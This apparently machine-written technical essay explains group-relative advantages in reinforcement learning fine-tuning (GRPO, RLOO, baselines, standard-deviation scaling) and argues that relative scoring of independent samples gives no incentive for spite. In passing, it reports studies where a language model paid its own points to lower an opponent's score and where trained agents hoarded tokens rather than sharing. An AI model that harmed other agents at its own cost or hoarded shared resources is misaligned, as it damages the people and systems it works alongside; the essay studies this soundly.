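# Group-relative advantages in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and why they are not competition between agents

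## What is being compared, and what counts as spite

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already produce fluent text. The model attempts a large set of questions or tasks, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Many current methods score an answer relative to other answers, either by subtracting the average score of a group or by using a judge's choice between two answers. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Developers have since adopted it widely for training reasoning models and agents, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*.

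Natural selection also works on relative success. In a small population, an animal can increase its share of the next generation by having more offspring or by reducing the number that others have. Biologists have long debated whether selection could therefore favor spite, meaning behavior that harms both the animal itself and others. This similarity raises the question of whether group-relative training could teach a language model to harm others. That depends mostly on whether the answers or agents being compared can affect one another's scores.

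### One question, eight samples

Suppose a model is being trained to answer the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The text of the question is the *prompt* x. The model is the *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y. The model's *weights* θ, a large collection of numbers, determine that distribution. The model samples its answer at random from the distribution, so the same weights can give a different answer each time.

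The training program has the model answer the prompt eight times. Each attempt, including its written reasoning and final answer, is a *sample* (researchers also say "rollout" or "completion"), and the eight samples form a *group*. Suppose three samples reach the correct answer, 24. One leaves out the factor 5 and reaches 12. Another multiplies the exponents in 2³ × 3² × 5 without first adding one to each, and reaches 6. The other three go wrong in other ways. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a *reward* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Where no checker exists, as for a poem, the reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers.

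The *update* is the change to the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives its basic form, which for a whole answer reads

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x).

The term on the right, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make sample y more probable. The size of A sets how far they move, and its sign sets whether the sample becomes more or less probable. In the simplest group-relative method, A is the sample's reward minus the group's mean reward. This difference is the *advantage*, and the number subtracted is the *baseline*. Here the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct sample has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375. In practice, each update combines many prompts, and the program then generates new samples with the updated weights.

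This procedure is now routine. The introductory example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training library, uses it to train a small model with half a billion parameters on a public set of mathematics problems, with a reward for accuracy. The run takes about a day on eight graphics processors.

All eight samples come from one set of weights, and the update changes that same set. Gong and colleagues describe the samples as independent draws from one distribution, given the prompt. Sample 3 is not part of the model's input when it generates sample 4. The weights that produced the answer 12 also produced the answer 24, so a low-scoring sample does not belong to a separate lineage that a better one displaces. The training objective is the expected reward of an answer from the policy, averaged over the prompts. With a checker like the one above,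 that objective contains no term for how an answer compares with others, and the comparison is used only to calculate the update.

### Why relative scoring looks like rivalry

The vocabulary sounds more combative. Researchers talk of groups, relative advantage and answers that beat the average, and Lambert explains a GRPO advantage as the value of a completion relative to its "peers". A sample's advantage does depend on the other samples in its group. If a fourth sample had reached 24, the mean would have risen to 0.5 and the advantage of each correct sample would have dropped from 0.625 to 0.5. In a group of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.875 if the other seven are correct, but zero if they are all wrong too. In the second case the question contributes nothing to the update, and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) aims to reduce this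 wasted computation. Anyone looking only at the advantages could reasonably conclude that each sample gains when the others fail.

A concern for relative standing can also make harm worthwhile. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) let participants spend points to change an anonymous partner's score. Each point spent could add three points to the partner's score or remove three. Someone who spends 10 points to remove 30 loses 10 points but gains 20 relative to the partner. A process that rewarded people for their *relative payoff* (their own payoff minus the average payoff in their comparison group, which here is just the partner) would reward this choice, although both people lose points.

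The strongest version of the worry in the machine learning literature comes from Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They call group-relative methods the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. They prove that under certain rewards GRPO trains each response to beat the others in its group in a zero-sum tournament, and they liken this to the selection on relative payoff that favors spite in finite populations, citing the biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1970 work. Their result applies when a sample's reward depends on the other samples in its group, as when a designer adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. The divisor question concerns ordinary rewards, where each sample's reward depends on that sample alone. For these rewards, Gao, Shi and colleagues accept the classical argument that subtracting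 the group's mean reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report on AI and conflict by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes a similar restriction. It suggests, among other precautions, not selecting agents on relative performance in *multi-agent* tasks. In its example, several agents act in the same environment and the one with the highest fitness wins, so an agent can improve its chance of coming first by damaging the others.

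### Spite as behavior and spite as motive

Biologists use "spite" for a kind of behavior. Following Hamilton, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, call an act spiteful when it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the individual that performs it and the individual on the receiving end. Fitness here means the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. The definition leaves out what the animal wants or feels, which is why biologists can discuss spite in bacteria. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, place it in a fourfold classification of social acts:

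| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutualism | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses or breaks even** | Altruism | Spite |

Foster and colleagues allow a weak form of spite in which the actor breaks even, whereas Patel and colleagues require a loss. The stricter definition suits this question better. A harmful habit that doesn't lower the agent's own reward might survive training simply because training doesn't discourage it, but a habit that does lower it needs some incentive to persist.

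Much harmful behavior belongs in the selfish cell of the table. Male bower birds wreck the bowers that other males build to attract mates. Some mosquito larvae, before they pupate, kill the larvae around them without eating them. Hamilton classed both acts as selfish, though they look gratuitous, because the bird reduces the success of its competitors and the mosquito removes animals that could have eaten it while it was a helpless pupa. An AI agent that takes a resource from another agent and earns reward by using it is also selfish. Such behavior may be as dangerous as spite, but ordinary reward maximization explains it without relative scoring.

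To apply the biological definition of spite to a model in training, we have to decide what counts as fitness. The sensible choice is the reward before any baseline is subtracted. An act is then spiteful if it lowers both the agent's own reward and another's. If we used advantages instead, a spiteful act could count as a gain for the actor if it lowered the comparison group's rewards enough. Patel and colleagues make a closely related criticism of older models of spite in small populations, which they argue overlooked the benefit to the actor when its competitors are harmed.

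Behavior in this sense is fairly easy to measure. In one game in *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like preferences in language models, Qwen-3-30B gave up four of its own points to reduce its opponent's score. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained with collective rewards, tracked a smaller version of the model during training. In one test, each agent divided tokens between itself, its team and wider uses. Spiteful behavior toward the other group fell sharply after training step 100 and only partly returned. Agents kept more tokens for themselves instead of cooperating more generally. The share they kept rose from 20% to between 47% and 58%, and a pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%.

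Spite can also mean a motive. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". The motive may be general, or it may apply only to agents that have wronged it or that belong to a particular group. A spiteful agent values the harm for its own sake, so an agent that punishes a cheat to deter others from cheating is not spiteful in this sense, however severe the punishment. Macé and colleagues focus on motives because they expect agents to protect their preferences, making those preferences more stable than the rest of their behavior. They describe four ways in which training might produce a spiteful motive, only one of which involves directly rewarding harm to others.

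Spiteful motives and spiteful behavior don't always occur together. An agent with a spiteful motive might do no harm for years because it has no opportunity, or might harm others only when it profits, which counts as selfish behavior. A costly attack can also have a motive other than spite. The Qwen-3-30B model in *neuralFOMO* began by cooperating and changed course only after its opponent made an aggressive move. The four points it lost could reflect a desire to hurt the opponent, an attempt to deter further aggression, or a pattern of retaliation learned from human writing.

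Telling these apart requires comparing behavior across situations. Watson and colleagues describe two animal experiments that come close to doing this. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more, however the partner had got it, which looks like spite. Even in these experiments, researchers can only infer the motive from a pattern of acts. A training signal that rewards costly harm would be direct evidence about behavior and only indirect evidence about motive.

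### Whose reward can an action change?

Everyday talk of "competitors" conflates two groups of agents. An agent's *comparison group* is the set of agents whose scores are used to compute its baseline or rank. Its *co-players* are the agents that act in the same environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. In any training method, a relative signal can reinforce harm to others only if an agent's action can lower the reward of others in its comparison group. Lowering their advantages is not enough, because every correct answer to the divisor question does that without changing any other sample's reward.

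Training methods differ in this respect, and three arrangements cover most of the cases.

The divisor example uses *independent samples*. The model answers one prompt several times in separate runs, and a checker or a reward model scores each answer by itself. Training compares the scores within the group, but no run includes a co-player.

With *answers ranked by a judge*, the model again writes its answers separately, but the reward comes from comparing them. For instance, a person or another model might judge the answers in pairs, and each answer's reward would be the share of comparisons it wins. An answer's reward then depends on what the other answers contain, although the model still cannot see them while writing it.

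*Agents sharing an environment* can affect one another. They may play a game, trade in a market or edit the same files, and one agent can delete something that another needs. Whether a relative signal rewards the deletion depends on which agents the designer compares. *s³* (2026), which trains swarms of cooperating agents, runs eight separate team attempts at each problem, each with its own message board. Every member of a team gets the same advantage, calculated by comparing that team's reward with the mean of all eight. Because the comparison is between teams that don't interact, an agent that sabotaged a teammate would lower its own score without harming the other seven teams. If the designer instead scored each agent against the others on its own message board, an agent's co-players would also be its comparison group, and sabotage could improve its relative score.

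## Subtracting a baseline from the reward

In the divisor example, the update multiplies each sample's direction, ∇ log π(y | x), by its advantage instead of its reward. A short proof shows that, for independent samples, subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the goal of training, so relative scoring creates no incentive that the rewards don't contain.

### Where the update comes from

Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation, so that π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward,

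J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. The weights θ affect J only through the probabilities, because a given answer has the same reward whatever the weights are. The gradient, which is the direction in which J rises fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

No computer can evaluate this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. An identity from calculus gets around the problem. Since ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), it follows that ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), and substituting this gives

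∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)],

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from the policy. A training program can estimate an average by sampling. It draws a few answers, multiplies ∇ log π(y) for each one by its reward, and takes the mean. Any single estimate is noisy, but it is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions the estimates average out to ∇J.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this method REINFORCE, an acronym in which "Offset Reinforcement" means the reward minus a baseline. Baselines were therefore part of the method long before anyone sampled groups of answers from a language model. Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward if the baseline is independent of the learner's output, given the weights and the input.

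### Why the baseline drops out

Subtract a number b from the reward, and the expected update becomes

E[(r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)] = ∇J − E[b ∇ log π(y)].

The baseline makes no difference on average if the last term is zero. Showing this takes two steps:

1. If b is independent of y, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so E[b ∇ log π(y)] = E[b] × E[∇ log π(y)].
2. The second factor is zero for any policy, because E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

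Step 2 works because probabilities always sum to 1, so no change to the weights can raise all of them. Step 1 requires the baseline to be independent of y, given the prompt. The baseline can still be random and depend on the prompt. As Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, it can even depend on the other samples in the group, because those are independent of y.

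Han and Hu also describe the gradient as a covariance, a measure of how the reward and ∇ log π(y) vary together. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves that covariance unchanged.

The proof assumes that the current policy generated the samples. In practice, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model often run slightly different versions of the policy. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions corrects for this exactly. But developers usually cap the ratio so that a few samples don't dominate the update, and Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every reward can then change the expected update. Subtracting the group's mean removes this sensitivity, although some bias can remain if the program caps the ratio token by token. This bias comes from the mismatch between the two versions of the policy and doesn't let any sample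 affect another sample's reward.

### Two answers with rewards of 11 and 10

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 11 and B with a reward of 10. The policy has one parameter, a logit θ, and π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ makes A more probable. At θ = 0, each answer has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of log π with respect to θ is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 for A and −π(A) = −0.5 for B.

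The expected reward is 10 + π(A), and its slope is π(A) × (1 − π(A)) = 0.25. An unbiased method has to produce this number on average.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Slope of log π | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 10 | −0.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| **Average** | 10.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| **Variance** | | | 27.56 | 0 |

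Without a baseline, half of the samples push the policy toward the worse answer. The program would have to average 441 samples just to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the size of the slope it is estimating. With a baseline of 10.5, one sample gives the exact slope. B's reward of 10 is below average for this prompt, so drawing B now makes B less probable.

Williams describes the same situation for a learner with two outputs and only positive rewards. Without a baseline, the learner's output probabilities follow a biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. Any baseline between the two rewards makes every update raise the probability of the better output.

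The mean reward is not always a good baseline. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) give an example in *ABC* with two answers, rewarded 1 and 0, in which subtracting the exact mean increases the variance whenever the better answer has a probability above 2/3. At a probability of 0.9, the gradient estimates without a baseline are 0.1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse one. With a baseline of 0.9, they are 0.01 and 0.81. Weighted by the answers' probabilities, both pairs average 0.09, but the variance is 64 times as high with the baseline.

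The best baseline is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to answers with a larger ∇ log π(y). In this example it is 0.1 and removes all the variance. Han and Hu suspect that the plain mean may be far from optimal for language models, because longer answers have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

A baseline can also affect where training ends up. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyzes natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps when it samples a rare action. Without a baseline, the learner may draw a mediocre action several times in a row, push its probability close to 1 and never recover. Subtracting the expected reward prevents this by making the steps less aggressive, even though the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. So a baseline can determine whether training finds the answer with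 the highest reward, but it doesn't change which answer that is.

### Estimating the average reward

Nobody knows a prompt's mean reward in advance, so the training program has to estimate it. One method, which Williams discusses, is to keep a running average of past rewards. Another is to train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train many early chatbots, uses a critic. The critic makes each prediction from the prompt and the text so far, before the policy picks the next token, so the prediction doesn't depend on that token.

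Training a critic takes a lot of computation because, as Lambert notes, the critic in language model training is usually a large language model too, and the program has to update it alongside the policy. If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors don't change the average update. But common ways of computing advantages also use its predictions in place of part of the actual reward, and Pan and colleagues note that its errors can then bias the update.

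Group methods do without a critic and use the other answers to the same prompt. The *leave-one-out baseline* for sample i in a group of G is the mean reward of the other samples,

b_i = (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1).

REINFORCE with this baseline is called RLOO. In the divisor group, three of the eight samples were correct. For a correct sample, two of the other seven are correct, so its baseline is 2/7 and its advantage is 0.714. For a wrong sample, the baseline is 3/7 and the advantage is −0.429. The model draws each sample separately, so a sample's baseline does not depend on its answer, and the proof applies exactly.

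The simpler method from the previous section subtracts the mean of all eight rewards, including the sample's own. This breaks the independence condition, because a sample's own reward makes up 1/G of its baseline. The effect is easy to calculate. That share subtracts (1/G) × r(y) ∇ log π(y) from the update, which on average is ∇J/G. The other rewards in the baseline contribute nothing on average, so the expected update is

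(G − 1)/G × ∇J.

With eight samples, the expected update is 7/8 as long but has the same direction. The advantages shrink by the same factor, from 0.714 to 0.625 for a correct sample. A slightly higher learning rate, which controls the step size, makes up the difference. Han and Hu therefore regard RLOO as practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does bias the estimate, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) note in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

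Group averages need a reasonable number of samples. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared them with PPO's critic on four standard non-language control tasks. In one task, a simulated robot learns to run. The group method scored 334 against PPO's 679 when one simulation ran at a time, and 2,774 against 1,517 when 128 ran in parallel.

### Better baselines from small groups

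Generating answers with a large model is costly, so developers often use only four or eight samples per prompt. With four samples and rewards of 0 or 1, a leave-one-out baseline is the average of three numbers, and its only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, improve on this with an idea from statistics. When someone estimates several averages at once, pulling each estimate toward their common mean can reduce the total error. Their *shrinkage baseline* is

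b = (1 − λ) × (mean reward of the other answers to this prompt) + λ × (mean reward on the other prompts in the batch).

The program estimates λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the rewards on the other prompts. λ is larger when the per-prompt averages are noisy and smaller when the prompts differ a lot in difficulty. The formula never uses the reward of the sample being scored, so the update remains unbiased.

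In four experiments, the shrinkage baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% relative to RLOO. Zeng and colleagues also generated 128 answers per question to closely approximate the true mean reward. The shrinkage baseline's squared error against this estimate was 39.4% lower than RLOO's with two samples per question, 25.1% lower with four and 13.4% lower with eight. The gains in accuracy were more modest. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics, reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight samples, compared with 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% using the best competing baseline in each case. On logic puzzles, the relative improvement over RLOO ranged from 4.8% to 15.2%.

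With this method, a sample's comparison group includes answers to other questions. A correct answer about divisors has a lower advantage if the model did well on a geometry problem in the same batch. It would be odd to call those two answers rivals, but the arithmetic is the same as for two answers to one question.

Researchers continue to modify the baseline. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) cites methods that replace the mean with the median or another quantile, and proposes shifting the baseline for subgroups of answers within a group. Changes like these need checking against step 1 of the proof. For example, a median that includes the sample's own reward depends on that sample, and the effect of this dependence is in general more complicated than a constant factor.

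### When the baseline depends on the answer

If answers A and B from the earlier example have separate baselines of 11 and 9, drawing A produces an advantage of 0 and no update. Drawing B produces an advantage of 1 and an estimate of −0.5. The average estimate is −0.25, so training moves toward the worse answer. Step 1 no longer holds because the baseline b changes with the answer y.

The remedy is to add back what the baseline took away. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, give the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

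(r(y) − b(y)) ∇ log π(y) + ∇E[b(y)].

In the example, E[b(y)] is 9 + 2π(A), which has a slope of 0.5. Adding this to −0.25 gives the correct 0.25.

Several earlier papers had proposed baselines of this kind, with the correction, because a baseline that takes the action into account can predict the reward more accurately and so remove more noise. Tucker and colleagues measured how much noise there was to remove by dividing the variance of the update into the parts due to the situations the learner encounters, the action it picks, and what happens afterward. A baseline can reduce only the part due to the action. On simulated robots, learned baselines that depended on the action left about as much variance in the update as ordinary ones did.

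That left the good results in the earlier papers unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues read the code that accompanied three of them. In each case, the code differed from the unbiased method described in the paper. These differences introduced some bias but lowered the variance, and they accounted for the improvements.

Pan and colleagues have since applied the corrected idea to language models. Their critic estimates how much each token raised or lowered the expected reward, which the method uses to remove noise. At the start of training, an ordinary learned baseline reduced the variance by about 30% compared with no baseline. The token estimates reduced it further for two of the three model sizes. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest model averaged 53.2% with the full method and 29.5% with plain REINFORCE.

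### Advantages that sum to zero

The advantages in the divisor group add up to 3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0, as they always do when a group's mean is subtracted from its rewards. In game theory, a game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do, so one player can gain only if another loses. Despite this similarity, group-relative training does not turn eight attempts at a question into a zero-sum game that the model learns to play.

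This objection is wrong because advantages are not payoffs. If a fourth sample had reached 24, the other advantages would have fallen, but only because the program would have subtracted a higher mean. The other seven rewards would have stayed the same, and the group's total reward would have risen from 3 to 4. The players in a zero-sum game can't all do better at once, but the samples do when training succeeds. If all eight samples are correct, the total reward is 8 and every advantage is zero.

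The sum of the advantages also depends on which baseline the developer chooses. Advantages from a critic, a running average or a shrinkage baseline don't generally add up to zero. With the fixed baseline of 10.5 in the two-answer example, two draws of A have advantages of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. All unbiased baselines give the same expected update, whether or not their advantages add up to zero, so a zero sum can't create an incentive to harm others.

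The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so making answer A more probable makes answer B less probable. This also happens in REINFORCE without a baseline, and B's reward stays the same when B becomes rarer. For rewards of 0 and 1, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the leave-one-out update is proportional to the average direction for the correct samples minus the average direction for the wrong ones. The expected value of this update is the gradient of the probability of a correct answer.

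The proof also locates the place where an incentive to harm would have to enter. With a leave-one-out baseline, the reward of sample j appears in the update for sample i through the term

−(1/(G − 1)) × r(y_j) ∇ log π(y_i).

If the content of y_i could lower r(y_j), as it can when agents share an environment, this term would on average make the versions of y_i that lower r(y_j) more probable. But when the model generates its samples separately and a checker scores each one by itself, y_i has no effect on r(y_j), and the term averages to zero.

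## How GRPO scores each answer against its group

Subtracting the group's mean leaves the goal of training unchanged. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, and this changes the goal. When answers are either right or wrong, the effect is mild, and training still pushes toward correct answers on every prompt. When rewards vary in size, the division can make training favor a kind of answer with a lower average reward. This happens because the division removes information about the size of rewards, not because one answer lowers another's reward.

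### The algorithm step by step

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. They wanted to do without PPO's critic. Apart from being costly, the critic was hard to train, because it had to make a prediction at every token, while the reward model usually scored only the last one. GRPO works in five steps:

1. The current policy generates G answers to each question in a batch. DeepSeek used G = 64.
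2. A reward model or a checker scores each answer by itself, giving the rewards r_1 to r_G.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, so answer i has the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean) / std.
4. Every token in answer i receives the same advantage, A_i.
5. The program adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. A clip and a penalty limit how far the policy moves.

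In a group of four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25. The division makes all four advantages 2.31 times as large, so this group's update is larger but points in the same direction. When the program adds up updates from many groups, the division changes their relative weights, because each group is scaled by its own standard deviation.

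The clip applies to ρ, the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. For each token, the program maximizes the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A, where clip(ρ) is ρ confined to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page in the manual of a widely used training library, gives 0.2 as the default for ε. In the example, the objective for a token in the correct answer rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2 and is flat above that. For a token in a wrong answer, the objective rises as ρ falls to 0.8 and is flat below that. The clip matters only when the program updates the weights several times on the same answers, since every ratio is 1 at the first update. DeepSeek made a single update per batch.

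The penalty keeps the policy close to a *reference model*, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token it equals

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

which is zero if the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token half as probable under the reference model as under the policy has a penalty of 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by 0.04 before subtracting it from the objective. Neither the clip nor the penalty compares one answer with another.

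When every token in an answer gets the same advantage, an update that reinforces a correct solution also reinforces any pointless detour in it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* identifies this as GRPO's main weakness in multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. In that version, the program normalizes the step scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it.

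### Groups with equal rewards

Every advantage is zero when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Such a group contributes only the KL penalty to the update.

Groups often give no signal because all their answers receive the same reward. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, a group has equal rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 0.32 for four answers with p = 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With four answers per problem, 59% of groups would give no signal. The share falls to 44% with eight answers and 17% with 64. About 11% of the problems would give no signal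 at any group size, assuming that problems the model always or never solved in its 64 attempts have success rates of exactly 1 or 0.

A popular remedy is *dynamic sampling*, part of a variant of GRPO called DAPO. The program discards groups in which every answer got the same reward and samples more prompts until it has enough groups with differing rewards. *State2State* (2026) trains language-model agents using standard GRPO advantages, with dynamic sampling as the only addition. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples.

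A more detailed reward can also provide a signal. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), the reward for the GRPO comparison runs combines success on a test with task-specific adjustments. Eight successful attempts can then still differ in reward because of their length or how they ended, but eight failures give no update.

### What GRPO maximizes when answers are right or wrong

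Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) proved that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the average GRPO update is the gradient of h(p), where h is an increasing function. The result leaves out the clip and the KL penalty and assumes that the current policy generated the answers.

The proof looks at one sample and holds the others fixed. Suppose s of the other G − 1 samples are correct. The sample's advantage then has only two possible values, b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong. For a group of four, they are:

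| Correct answers among the other three | Advantage if correct (b_s) | Advantage if wrong (a_s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

The average update for this sample is the sum of advantage × ∇π(y) over all possible answers y. The correct answers contribute b_s ∇p. The wrong ones have a total probability of 1 − p, so they contribute a_s ∇(1 − p), which is −a_s ∇p. Together, they give

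(b_s − a_s) ∇p.

This step relies on the model generating its samples separately, so that s doesn't depend on the answer. The direction is ∇p whatever the other samples did, and s affects only the length of the update. Averaging over s gives κ(p) ∇p, where κ(p) is the average gap. Every gap is positive, so κ(p) is too, and any function h with slope κ(p) increases with p.

For a group of four, the average gap is 1.73 − 0.46 p(1 − p), which is almost constant, so GRPO with four samples comes very close to maximizing p itself. For two samples, both gaps are 1 and the match is exact. In large groups, the mean approaches p and the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the gap approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived the same function another way, by treating the division as a change to the reward.

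The function 2 arcsin √p rises from 0 at p = 0 to π (here the number 3.14) at p = 1. Like every increasing function of p, it is highest when the policy is certain to answer correctly. Davis and Recht point out that if the policy is flexible enough to master every prompt, it does best on the whole training set by answering every prompt correctly every time. A failed sample does not make the others more valuable under this objective, because h depends only on the policy's own success rate.

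The KL penalty keeps the policy somewhat short of this optimum. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyzed where training settles with this penalty. They found that for questions with two possible answers, the reward is likely to dominate the reference model's preferences at the usual penalty strength of 0.04.

Davis and Recht place GRPO in a family of methods that maximize different increasing functions of p. Fine-tuning on only the correct answers in each group approximately maximizes log p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would approximately maximize the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They compare the debate over which is best to the one between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which each do better on some tasks but give similar results with enough data.

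### The update as an average over pairs

Another way to analyze the group is to split it into pairs. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the update with a leave-one-out baseline is the average, over all pairs of samples in the group, of

½ (r_i − r_j) (∇ log π(y_i) − ∇ log π(y_j)).

Statisticians call this kind of average a *U-statistic*. In the group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, three of the six pairs contain the correct answer and a wrong one. Each of these pairs makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong one less probable. In each of the other three pairs, both answers have the same reward, so the pair contributes nothing.

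Even one pair of answers gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary gradient, although it looks like a contest in which one answer rises at the expense of the other. Multiplying out the expression gives four terms. Two multiply a sample's reward by its own direction, and each averages to ∇J, the gradient of the expected reward. The other two multiply one sample's reward by the other's direction, and they average to zero because the samples are independent, as in the proof for baselines. Half the sum of these averages is ∇J.

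The theory of U-statistics also explains why a group mean can replace a critic. Zhou and colleagues split the error of the update into two parts. The first would remain even if the baseline were the prompt's true mean reward, and it shrinks as 1/G. The second comes from estimating that mean, and it shrinks as 1/G², so in large groups the method does almost as well as one with a perfect critic. They also prove that no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better in large groups. The proof assumes a sample's reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of its ∇ log π(y), which is doubtful for language models because of the effects of answer length that Han and Hu describe.

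Gong and colleagues use the same analysis to choose the group size. If each update uses B prompts with G answers each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

The constant c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, c₂ is the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. With a fixed budget of BG answers, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the first term grows as the third shrinks. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁), which is four when c₃ is nine times c₁ and eight when c₃ is 49 times c₁.

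Zhou and colleagues concluded that the best group size depends on the training data and the model's architecture but not on how long training lasts. Gong and colleagues found that the best size can change during a run, so they re-estimate it every 50 updates after the early stage. In their experiments on mathematics and programming tasks, this method consistently outperformed fixed group sizes and modestly increased training time. Both analyses treat the group as a set of repeated measurements, whose number determines how precise the estimate is.

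These formulas describe the version of GRPO without the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick have an exact formula for the full version with rewards of 0 and 1. If k of the G answers are correct, the update is

σ × (average direction of the correct answers − average direction of the wrong answers),

where σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ². Either way, the multiplier is largest when half of the answers are correct.

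### Uneven weight across prompts

Because σ is always less than 1, replacing σ² with σ enlarges every update, most of all for groups in which nearly all answers get the same score. Very easy and very hard questions therefore gain weight relative to those in the middle, an effect that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

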